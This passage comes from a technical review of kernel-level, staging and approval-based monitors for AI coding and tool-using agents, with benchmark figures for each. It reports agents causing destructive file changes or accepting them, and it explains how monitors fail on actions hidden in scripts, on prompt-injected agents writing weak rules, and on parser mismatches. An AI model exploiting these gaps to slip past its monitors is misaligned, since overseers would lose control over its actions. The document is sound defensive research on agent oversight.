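The three monitors that checked tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations. They did worse when the forbidden action happened inside a script or another program, where it wasn't visible in the tool call. This is the clearest evidence for enforcement in the kernel, although such cases made up two thirds of the test's violations by design. The test also used the same model as the agent and as the judge of its behaviour. When the test was repeated with another model in both roles, ActPlane scored 77.4%.

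A separate safety test covered 361 workplace tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

How well ActPlane resists an attacker depends on when its rules were loaded. An agent can't remove or weaken a rule that was loaded before the agent started. If a prompt injection takes over an agent that writes its own rules, the attacker can have it write weak ones, so those rules help mainly against honest mistakes.

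### Rules about what an agent has already read

*Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), shows how a record of earlier steps can distinguish two identical commands. In one example, an agent may read a company's inventory but may not send it outside. The agent uploads a harmless status report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory into the report, which gives the report the label "sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it.

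Tether doesn't use eBPF. It runs each command in a temporary layer before accepting its effects, and records system calls with an older and slower tool called `strace`. Sistla and colleagues compared it with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on recorded sessions from two benchmarks:

| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless sessions blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
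| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it covers only sessions in which Tether can trace and interpret every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. It also leaves out attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as putting harmful code in a file the agent has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no monitor of this type can make. They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

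Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line didn't reveal them, although system calls did. But system calls don't show whether the agent saw what a program read, and this causes some of Tether's false alarms. Of the 74 harmless sessions Tether blocked, 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the computer. The search program opens secret files along with the rest, so Tether has to assume that the agent has read them, even if the search printed nothing from them.

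ContractWarden, from the team behind Agent-Warden, applies a simpler version of this idea with eBPF. A person assigns each listed file or folder one of three settings: "allow", "deny" or "no egress". A process that reads a "no egress" file can keep working locally but can no longer send data over the network, even through a connection it opened earlier. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *ContractWarden* that it passed all 570 runs of their 19 security tests. The tests show that the kernel enforces the settings, but not that people choose the right ones.

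ContractWarden slowed file-heavy programs by 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a physical computer. Cui and colleagues also tested ActPlane on the same programs, which it slowed by 33% to 179%. ActPlane's own paper reports slowdowns of 1.9% for replaying an agent's actions and up to 8.4% for compiling Linux.

Both sets of figures can be right. In ActPlane's own measurements, 100 active rules increase the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. That would add about 13 seconds to a program that opens a million files, but only a few thousandths of a second to an agent that opens a few hundred between replies from its model.

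### Why the kernel can't recognize an email

A system call describes an operation in terms of files, processes and connections, but a policy may be written in other terms. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for agent monitors, points out that an eBPF monitor receives calls such as `connect()` and `write()`, not "send email" or "query database". The same two calls could send a weekly report to a colleague or a customer list to a stranger.

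For this reason, Errico rates kernel monitoring as strong only for actions that are always forbidden, such as opening a protected file or connecting to a known malicious address. Kernel monitoring does poorly on actions that are normally acceptable but wrong in context. On its own, it also can't make an exception when the user has asked for a normally forbidden action, such as deleting records after a request to "clean up my test data". Under the specification, a product that relies on eBPF alone can't claim to conform, and Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a second line of defence behind a monitor with access to the session.

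A monitor in the kernel can enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as sending data out after reading sensitive files. Errico writes that the kernel can't determine whether an agent is doing this without context from the application, but ContractWarden enforces such a rule inside the kernel, and ActPlane can express one. Both cautiously assume that a process that has read a sensitive file might send its contents. The objection is right about purpose, since neither system can tell whether the user wanted the file sent.

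Kashyap and colleagues try to take the user's wishes into account with a system called Argus. It records the user's request at the start of the session and compares the agent's system calls with it. It uses fixed checks for common behaviour and semantic analysis for cases that the low-level events don't settle. When Argus finds a violation, it holds the operation, ends only the process responsible and explains the problem to the agent, which can try another approach a limited number of times.

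In tests with four models, Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks, and the rate ranged from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on the tasks. The benchmark has only 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, and Kashyap and colleagues built it themselves.

Argus has better evidence of an agent's effects than a monitor that reads only tool calls, but it still has to interpret the request. A complete list of system calls wouldn't show what "clean up the PR" permits, and auto mode's classifier often got that kind of question wrong.

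### Effects on other machines

The local kernel also can't record what happens on someone else's computer. Suppose an agent sends a remote calendar service one request to read tomorrow's appointments and another to cancel them all. For each request, the kernel records a connection to the same address and some encrypted data, so a monitor with only that record has to treat the requests alike.

AgentSight copies text before encryption, which can help if the tool uses a library that the monitor covers. The monitor then gets the request, such as "cancel event 4417", but this is only the information that a monitor reading tool calls would already have. The request doesn't show whether the service carried it out, who received a cancellation notice, or what else the service changed. The code that determines this runs under a different kernel, usually another company's.

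This gap affected ActPlane's results. Some of the 28 unsafe tasks it failed to stop involved uploads or database changes inside a service. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the agent achieved the same effect by a path its hooks didn't cover. More hooks could have helped, because the researchers controlled the containers in which the services ran. They wouldn't help with a commercial service that runs on its provider's machines. When the agent itself runs on its vendor's servers, as ChatGPT does, the customer has no access to the kernel.

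A local monitor can still control which services an agent reaches. Sistla and colleagues show that Tether can block database connections altogether when it can't interpret the queries. Blocking them prevents effects the monitor can't observe, but it also stops every harmless query, so this approach suits an agent that rarely needs the database. For an agent that updates customer records, the monitor would need evidence from the database, such as its log of changed rows.

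## Can a monitor inspect an action's effects before they become permanent?

A monitor that judges a command before it runs has to predict the effects, and one that reads the kernel's record afterwards may find the harm already done. For changes to files, the harness can instead run the command on a copy of the files, compare the result with the original, and then decide whether to keep the changes. This is called *staging*, and Tether already does a version of it when it runs commands in a temporary layer.

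Staging usually relies on *copy-on-write*, which puts a separate layer over the real files. When the agent changes a file, the new version goes into the layer and the original stays unchanged. The agent still reads the originals of any files it hasn't changed. When it finishes, a person or a policy compares the layer with the originals, then commits the changes to the real files or discards them.

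This gives the monitor the fact it was missing in the `git reset --hard` example. In the clean repository, the difference contains no changes to the project's files. In the repository with uncommitted work, it lists every file that would lose that work, and the real files still contain it.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports said whether recovery was possible, 40% of the cases were at least partly unrecoverable, and 42% of cases involved harm outside the project folder, where version control usually doesn't help. People mostly report bad outcomes, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage, but they suggest that backups and Git leave many cases uncovered.

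### From six operations to one difference

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that stages the changes an agent's commands make to files anywhere on the machine. It has a store for the contents of new and changed files, a map that links each path to its current contents, and a journal of changes to the map. Because the map is separate from the contents, YoloFS can rename a huge folder by updating the map, without copying any files.

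Their worked example starts with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent's commands then make six system calls:

| Operation | Change to the map | Files in the agent's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | `a/x` leads to staged file 1 | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write to `a/x` | None, because the text goes into staged file 1 | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
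| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1, `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
| 5. Create folder `c` | `c` leads to a new staged folder | As before, plus an empty `c` |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

Meanwhile, the real folder `a` still holds the original three files. For the review, YoloFS replays the journal and compares each path with the original. The reviewer learns that `a` is now `c/b`, that `x` is gone, and that `y` has changed.

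That description of the result is correct, but it leaves out how the agent got there. The agent deleted the original `y` and put its new version of `x` in that place, so "modified" could wrongly suggest that it edited the original file. This doesn't matter for a policy about the final state of the files. For anyone who wants the steps, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists what that command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit.

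Staging can't undo a read. If the agent has read a password, discarding the layer won't remove it from the agent's context. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens certain paths, which by default include those in the user's home folder. The prompt shows the path, the operation and the program, so it is easier to judge than a 300-character command.

### What agents did with the difference

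To test whether agents notice harm in such a list, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command has a destructive side effect. For instance, a code formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging script deletes the source code. After each command, Claude Code received a summary of the changed files but no instruction to look for damage.

With YoloFS, the agent undid the harm on its own in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, which stayed in the staging layer. Without YoloFS, Claude Code damaged the real files in 10 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the remaining one. Codex asked the user in all 11, but its prompt showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

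In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the harm, it had the facts but misjudged them. One deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. Auto mode's classifier made similar mistakes when it identified a deletion but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

Zhong and colleagues classify these three cases as correctable by the user. They are right, but a script played the user, so we don't know how many people would have rejected the changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion unusually easy to spot.

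A second test used 112 simple file tasks. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them and averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions. These counts include only requests that stop the agent from continuing, not the time a user would spend on the final review.

### Three places to hold a change

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that needs no administrator rights or special file system. A Linux feature called seccomp user notification pauses selected system calls and passes them to a supervisor process. When a program tries to write a file, the supervisor redirects the write to a separate folder. When the program lists a folder, the supervisor merges the original entries with the new ones. At the end, the user can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

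*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives each agent a clone of the project. The agent edits the clone directly, and a sandbox prevents it from writing to the real project. On file systems that support it, the clone shares storage with the original until one of them changes, so it takes up little space. The clone leaves out bulky folders, including the one that holds Git's history, so it isn't suited to trying out a hard reset.

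| | YoloFS | Sandlock | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where writes go | A staging area managed by a file system in the kernel | A separate folder, by way of a supervisor | A clone of the project |
| How it finds changes | Replays a journal | Keeps changed files in the separate folder | Compares file sizes and modification times |
| Edits by others in the meantime | Leaves conflicts to other tools | No stated method for resolving conflicts | Merges them or refuses the commit |
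| Reported cost | File reads and writes at nearly normal speed | About 5 ms to start a command | 6 to 35 ms to clone 1,000 files |

The overhead figures in the table measure different things. Sandlock's 5 milliseconds is the time to start a program, and its other main test used a database benchmark that provides little evidence about file capture. The supervisor has to handle each redirected file operation, so a program that touches many files could slow down much more. Sandlock can avoid this by using a dedicated file system called BranchFS, but when Zhong and colleagues tested BranchFS against YoloFS, BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build.

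Aegis OS saves time by not reading every file. If a file in the clone has the same size and modification time as the baseline copy, Aegis OS treats it as unchanged, unless the file is so recent that its timestamp can't rule out a change. This cut the time to check 1,000 files from 542 milliseconds to 7. An edit that preserves both values would be missing from the difference, but Aegis OS wouldn't commit it either, so the real project would stay unchanged.

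### When someone else has edited the file

If a developer edits the project while the agent is working, the difference is based on an outdated version of the project. If Aegis OS copied the agent's version over the real one, it would erase the developer's edits.

Aegis OS therefore compares three versions of each changed file: the baseline from when the agent started, the current real file, and the agent's file. If the agent adds three lines at the top and the developer changes a function 40 lines further down, Aegis OS keeps both edits because they change different parts of the baseline. If the agent and the developer change the same line in incompatible ways, it refuses the whole commit and reports the line. In Zhao's tests, it detected all 10 conflicts of this kind and left the real files unchanged.

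Merging by line can still produce a broken program. One agent may rename a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. The edits are on different lines, so they merge without a conflict, but the code no longer compiles. Aegis OS can run a check, such as the compiler, on the merged files before it commits them, and this caught all 10 such cases. A compiler check adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while a full set of tests on a large project can take minutes. The check also finds only what it tests for, so a program that compiles but charges customers twice would pass unless a test covered that error.

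### When the difference is too long to read

Zhong and colleagues also used YoloFS in a Linux kernel work session that ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files. The commit took 3.5 extra seconds. A person reading the list of files at one per second would need about 28 hours.

Most of those files are probably build output that nobody needs to read, but a reviewer has to know which ones to skip. Filtering out build output brings back the problem of shortened records, since the filter would also hide the deletion of a client's only copy of some data if it was stored in `build`.

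Grouping changes by the command that made them helps a little. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) goes further and groups them by line of a script. Whenever the programmer saves the script, ShellVis reruns it in a copy-on-write layer and shows next to each line which files that line added, changed or removed. In the paper's demonstration, a script is supposed to sort photos into folders by year, but the folders don't exist. The script therefore renames each photo to its year, such as "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The programmer can see the mistake in the display before it affects the real photos.

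All seven programmers who tried ShellVis gave its sandboxing the highest rating for helpfulness. But several pointed out that it shows one pass through a loop at a time, so users could miss a problem in the passes that aren't on screen. The study didn't measure how many harmful changes people missed, and it had only seven volunteers, who were probably sympathetic to the idea. Some also said they would need to build trust in the tool. Their caution is justified, because the prototype redirects only some file accesses, and a script that uses full paths can still reach the real files.

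Fewer reviews would leave more time for each one. Using logs from 52 real sessions at one organization, Zhao estimated that a list of pre-approved commands would interrupt the user on 28.5% of tool calls. Reviewing only at each commit would reduce this to 5.0%. Aegis OS reduces it to 1.1% with leases, which let further commits through for a set time after one approval. But those further commits skip the inspection that staging made possible.

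### Files that do harm later

Even a short, readable difference may not reveal the harm. Suppose it contains one new line in a project's build script. The line does nothing until the developer next builds the project, when it runs with all of the developer's permissions.

In the earlier notation, committing the change turns the state *S* into a new state *S′*. The diff shows what changed, but not the effects Eff(*S′*, *b*) of every later action *b*, such as running the tests. A reviewer has to work those out by reading the code, and no method can do this for every program.

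Aegis OS handles the most obvious cases by file name. It keeps a list of files that other programs run automatically, such as build scripts, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at set moments) and the settings of automated test services. A commit that changes one of these files needs explicit approval, even during a lease. In 10 tests with such files, Aegis OS sent every commit to a person. Zhao wrote the tests to match the rule, so they show that the rule works as intended but don't show whether the list is complete.

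Ordinary source files can't be on the list, because nearly every commit would then need approval. Zhao acknowledges that an agent could put harmful code in a source file and that the developer might later run it outside the sandbox. Running builds inside the sandbox as well would limit the damage until the program goes into real use.

### Emails, payments and remote records

Staging depends on holding a change where only the agent can reach it, but an email leaves the machine when the agent sends it. Likewise, if the agent cancels appointments on a remote calendar, discarding the local layer won't restore them or recall the cancellation notices sent to the other guests.

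Systems that copy far more than files have the same limit. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a whole running desktop, including open windows and each program's memory, so that an agent can try something in the copy. The system closes connections to outside servers when it makes the copy, because a server can't safely treat two desktops as one client. Huang and colleagues state that TClone doesn't commit, merge or roll back effects such as emails and online payments. An agent that explores several copies in parallel could even send the same email from each.

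*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's files and memory to an earlier checkpoint in about 2 milliseconds, but it does not undo changes on other machines. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, the restored memory contains no trace of it, so the agent may pay again. DeltaBox repeats downloads, which is harmless. For operations that change remote records, Dong and colleagues say the outside service or the agent's software has to help.

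| Substitute | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The harness holds an outgoing message until someone accepts the agent's work | The agent can't use a reply that hasn't come |
| Service-side transaction | The remote service keeps the change provisional until a final confirmation | The service has to offer this |
| Compensating action | A second action offsets the first, such as a refund | It doesn't erase what happened in between |
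| Approval | A person decides before the request goes out | The person judges a request, not its effects |

Delayed release comes closest to staging. Wang and Zheng suggest it as a future addition to Sandlock, whose proxy could hold web requests until the user commits the file changes. This suits a report that the agent emails at the end of a task, but not a hotel booking whose confirmation number the agent needs for the next step. Waiting can also change the effect, since a €40 train ticket may cost €90 by the time somebody approves the purchase.

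Horowitz and Heer explain that a sandbox can reproduce a file system because it has the files and the rules for changing them, but it can't simulate the reply from an arbitrary remote server because it has neither for that server. They propose pausing the script and showing the user the request. The user could then approve it, reject it, or type in the reply they expect so that the rest of the script can run. If the user guesses wrong, every later change in the difference is based on a reply that the server never sent.

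A service-side transaction can show the monitor an action's actual effects before they become permanent. A database can make a change provisionally, report which rows it affected, and reverse it if the monitor rejects it. Many databases support this for short periods, but email and payment services typically don't offer customers this option.

Compensating actions repair harm instead of preventing it. A refund may return all the money, but a follow-up correction doesn't make the recipient of a confidential email forget what it said. An agent can also fail to compensate because it has lost the details it needs, such as the guest list of a meeting it deleted. Saving those details before the action would make compensation more dependable.

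### Predicting effects instead of observing them

When a monitor can't try an action safely, it can have a model predict the outcome. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They argue that most guardrails check only whether an action looks safe now. In their example, an agent needs a newer version of Python for a project and changes the one the operating system uses. This looks like an ordinary upgrade, but it breaks other programs that depend on the old version, and fixing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

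SafePred checks each proposed action in four steps:

1. It gives a language model a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the safety policies, the most recent steps and the agent's plan.
2. The model predicts the next state of the screen. It separately predicts longer consequences, such as whether the action would create an obstacle that nobody can reverse.
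3. The model lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action can run. If no proposed action passes, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

SafePred describes an action's later effects in a general statement, such as "this will break other programs", instead of predicting each later screen. A model that got each screen right 95% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A general statement avoids that build-up of errors, but it is harder to check.

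Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. On WASP, agents with SafePred also did up to 21.4% better at their tasks than agents with guardrails that don't predict. The safety scores measure the agent and the guardrail together, so they aren't false negative rates for the guardrail. Chen and colleagues also classify all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks, so its results don't test the long-term predictions that motivate the method.

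They also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, and describe its safety as comparable to that of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Its 1,500 training examples came from OS-Harm, so good results on that benchmark would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

If the prediction omits a harmful effect, the model finds no violated policy and SafePred allows the action. If it includes harm that wouldn't happen, SafePred blocks a harmless action and the agent wastes time on alternatives. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, an approval is safe only if the predicted effects include everything in Eff(*S*, *a*), and a description of the most likely outcome doesn't guarantee that.

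For the hard resets, a model given only the command would always predict the most likely outcome, that no work is lost, and so would miss every destructive reset. Staging gives the monitor more information by running the command on the actual files.

Observing a test run can mislead when the action is then run again for real, because the files may have changed in between. ShellVis has this weakness, since its users test a script in the sandbox and then rerun it. YoloFS avoids it by committing the files that the reviewer inspected, without running the command again. A payment can't be held and committed this way unless the service supports transactions. If the monitor can't use one, it has to rely on a prediction or a person's judgement, and a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse.

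## Can the system be made to execute exactly what was approved?

Even a correct approval gives no protection if the system then runs something else. In the coding agents that Li tested, a checker interprets a command, and then a shell interprets the original text again, possibly differently. One remedy is to interpret the request once and execute that interpretation. Likewise, for payments and emails, the system should send the exact request that somebody approved.

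### Compiling a command once

Li built ShellPlan for commands written in the language of Bash, a widely used shell. It has four steps:

1. **Compile.** ShellPlan translates the text into a typed plan, which labels each part as a program, an argument, an output file and so on. It supports only part of Bash's language and escalates any command that uses the rest.
2. **Check.** The policy must permit every program in the plan, and the arguments must fit that program's specification.
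3. **Expand.** ShellPlan replaces variables and patterns such as `*.log` with their actual values. It then checks the arguments again, because a file name can look like an option.
4. **Execute.** It launches each program directly with the checked arguments. No shell receives the text.

The specifications are *positive*, meaning they list what a program may receive and reject everything else. They cover 20 programs, mostly for reading and searching files. The specification for `sort`, for instance, rejects options that would write a file or launch another program.

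Interpreting the command once would not have been enough without these specifications. Li tested 55 commands in which a permitted program had a forbidden effect through its own arguments. An early version of ShellPlan without specifications approved 32 of them, and the final version approved none. One commercial product with 15 handwritten checks for particular programs still approved 20 of the 55.

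Li's read-only policy doesn't permit `rm`, so the tidying command `rm -r build *.log` wouldn't run automatically. ShellPlan would escalate it to the user, who would still have to decide whether to approve it without a list of the forty files in `build`.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about this design:

- **Single interpretation.** ShellPlan launches only the programs in the approved plan, plus a few fixed read-only checks of its own. If it rejects a command, no part of that command runs.
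- **Effect containment.** An approved plan launches no unexpected programs and writes only to permitted files, apart from temporary files and small updates to Git's index.

The second theorem applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. It also assumes that the programs and settings outside the project folder are trustworthy, and that the 20 programs behave as specified. Li tested part of the last assumption by comparing how ShellPlan and the real programs read 1,213 options. An earlier round found nine mismatches, and the final version had none.

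The theorems about ShellPlan's design don't guarantee that its code follows that design. Two rounds of auditing found 14 security flaws in the code. In the third round, none of the 21 harmful test commands got past the read-only policies, but Li found that ShellPlan still had a gap in how it protects Git's own files when a policy permits writing. The theorems also don't cover confidentiality, so a permitted command could still read a private file outside the project.

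### Security and cost

Li assembled 4,174 test cases whose effects in real Bash broke the read-only policy, and ShellPlan admitted none of them. Many were generated from templates or were small variations on other commands, so they aren't 4,174 independent attacks. ShellPlan also admitted none of 207 harmful commands from rounds in which several models searched for weaknesses.

To measure the cost, Li had ten models attempt nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks each:

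| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The delay is negligible, but losing 19 harmless tasks is not. Four smaller models account for 15 of those losses. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, including all 36 standard development tasks. The other tasks were designed to involve shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Agents could often rewrite the command, and they completed 36 of the 54 harmless tasks in which ShellPlan escalated something. Nobody was available to approve the escalated commands, so a real user could have enabled agents to complete more tasks, but would have been interrupted more often.

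Results on recorded coding sessions varied much more. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75%) in one collection and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began with `cd`, which changes the current folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support it. `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, caused 90% of the escalations across both collections. Supporting both commands would probably remove most of the inconvenience in sessions like these.

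Programs that run a project's own code are a harder problem. ShellPlan can launch `npm test` exactly as approved, but the effect theorem doesn't cover what the tests do. When Li used a policy that permitted `pytest`, which runs tests written in Python, 44 of 398 admitted commands, all of them `pytest` runs, had effects outside the read-only policy.

ShellPlan can also create a new mismatch by behaving differently from the Bash that the agent expects. In one case, a harmless command printed an empty value where Bash prints "hello world". This broke no safety rule, but an agent could draw a false conclusion from the output. Such errors seem rare among the commands ShellPlan accepts, since its output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons from recorded sessions.

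### Using structured actions instead of commands

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that never parses shell language. The gate evaluates a structured action that specifies the operation, the files involved and where their paths really lead. A separate component translates commands into this form and marks some constructs as undecidable, such as pipelines, which feed one program's output into another. The agent can also submit a structured action directly, which avoids translation.

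In a test with 65 payloads, 25 got past the intended limits without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless payloads. But a structured format can still be interpreted in more than one way. Jing found two components that used the same field for different purposes, so the same request received opposite verdicts depending on which component had produced it.

### Approving a digest of the call

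Many agents act through tool calls and don't need a shell. If an approval specifies only "send an email", the recipient or the text can change before the email goes out. The system can prevent this by storing a *digest* of the call with the approval and running the call only if its digest still matches. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the whole call, and changing even one character of the call produces a different one.

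European payment rules already require something similar. The code that confirms an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). Their own system, ASU, covers all the arguments of a tool call:

1. A gateway on a separate machine writes the call in a standard form, so that identical calls always have identical digests.
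2. The gateway creates an approval card from the call itself. Any explanation from the agent appears separately, with a label marking it as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, their phone signs the digest.
4. The gateway executes its stored copy of the call, once.

The second step matters because a valid digest doesn't prevent a misleading description. When Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. It also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well users would read the card. Signing on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer.

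An approval should also expire after one use. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for agent permissions in which a permit covers one exact call and is used up even if the tool fails. The agent then needs a new approval to try again. This is a sensible precaution with payments, because a server may have taken the money even though its reply never arrived.

### What the digest doesn't cover

A digest of a call identifies the request but not the state it will run in. `git reset --hard` has the same digest in a clean repository and in one with three hours of uncommitted work. The files can also change between the approval and the reset.

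*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining a check and the action that depends on it into a single operation, so the agent can't do anything between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures together reduced the share of runs with a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw from 12% to 8%. An outside program could still change the state between the check and the action unless the combined operation locks it.

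Approved files have a similar problem, because a script may be unchanged while a file it loads has changed. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) therefore computes a digest over the script and every file it reaches through local references. The approval is *sound* if the digest covers all of these files, and *exact* if it covers nothing else.

For `npm test`, a sound digest would have to include `package.json`, the test script and any settings file it loads. A digest of the whole repository would also be sound, but fixing a typo in the documentation would cancel the approval. Neither digest would cover the contents of a remote database that the tests erase.

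### Recording four versions of a call

A monitor that can edit calls needs to keep more than one record of them. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe a monitor that checks whether each piece of personal data in a call may go to that destination for that purpose. It can block the call, remove or transform a value, or ask for a confirmation that applies only to the digest of the complete call. They record four versions separately. Suppose an agent includes a customer's income in a call to a marketing service, and the monitor removes it:

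| Version | Income included? | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | Yes | The agent tried to disclose it |
| Enforced by the monitor | No | The monitor removed it |
| Executed by the harness | No | The harness sent the corrected call |
| Received by the service | No | The income didn't reach the service |

Someone with only a log of the generated call would mistake this for a leak, and someone with only the received call would miss the attempt. If the enforced and executed versions differ, the system didn't run what the monitor approved. The received version is often the hardest to get, because an outside service would have to report it. Dong and colleagues used a local stand-in for the service. In their scripted check, the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all 3 permitted ones. This confirms that the mechanism works, but not how often it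 would catch real disclosures.

A monitor's later verdicts also depend on whether it distinguishes attempts from effects. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a monitor may keep rejecting valid requests if it treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation. But resetting the monitor after each block could erase the record that someone had withdrawn an approval. Ferrando proposes keeping the attempt in the audit history and judging the next request by the effects that actually happened.

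Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents unsafe effects, provided that every effect passes through the gate, the gate rejects every unsafe one, blocking actually stops the operation, and the system completes one check and its effect before starting the next. An unmonitored tool or two simultaneous payments could break these conditions even if each verdict were correct on its own.

### Effect contracts

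Matching the executed call to the approved one still doesn't establish what the call does. An *effect contract* lists the effects a tool may have, in a form that software can check. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) requires a contract to be sound in Zhang and Zhang's sense, so it must list every effect the call has, including any data that the service forwards to others. A contract can depend on the call's arguments, so the contract for an email to Bob would list a disclosure to Bob.

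But someone has to write these contracts and keep them accurate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service can start sharing data with a new recipient without changing its interface. The paper suggests detecting such changes by comparing code, developers' specifications and network traffic across versions. Customers who can't inspect the service's code may have to trust the contract much as they now trust a tool's description.

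### LeanGuard's rules and evidence

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a monitor whose policies and decision procedure are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of action.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
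- No applicable rule forbids it.
- LeanGuard can evaluate the rules without an error, so missing evidence can't count as permission.

The facts come from a snapshot of the company's database and a journal of earlier events. In one example, an agent working for a shop reads a note with hidden instructions and tries to charge an exchange to a gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. It would still block the call if the note included a statement that the customer had approved.

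A real confirmation covers one action with particular arguments, and the customer can use it only once. It is also tied to a snapshot of the data, so the customer has to confirm again if the order changes in the meantime. Tying the confirmation to the data addresses the main weakness of a digest that covers only the call, provided the snapshot includes everything relevant.

The proof shows that LeanGuard's decision procedure follows the policy's formal meaning for every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't need a new proof for each call. The proof doesn't show that the policy is right, the snapshot is accurate, or the software correctly interpreted a customer's "yes".

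Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Agents executed at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's policy forbids when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. The zero follows from the design, because the same policy blocks the calls and defines the violations. The effect on task completion is more informative: agents completed 70.9% of tasks when LeanGuard explained its denials and 72.7% without LeanGuard, a difference that could be due to chance.

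### When a contract can't determine the effect

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks and harmless tasks, LeanGuard used 199 tool contracts that the researchers had reviewed. It stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects:

| Type of call | Calls stopped |
|---|---|
| General shell commands | 2,728 |
| Stock and option trades | 1,143 |
| Telecom calls, mostly changes to records | 1,082 |
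| Other | 839 |

Shell commands make up 47% of the total because LeanGuard has no complete description of what an arbitrary command can do. Most of the stopped trades were market orders, which don't specify a price. Their cost depends on the market when the trade goes through, so a contract can't determine it from the call alone. About 40% of the 5,792 calls came from harmless tasks.

Agents' success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% with LeanGuard, but undetermined effects were not the main reason. Agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first refused to register a patient, and in 810 it first blocked a change that the agent had no permission or approval to make. An undetermined effect was the first obstacle in only 67. The agents were allowed to read data but not to change it. If they were allowed to change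 it, that number could rise, because they might get far enough to run into more undetermined effects.

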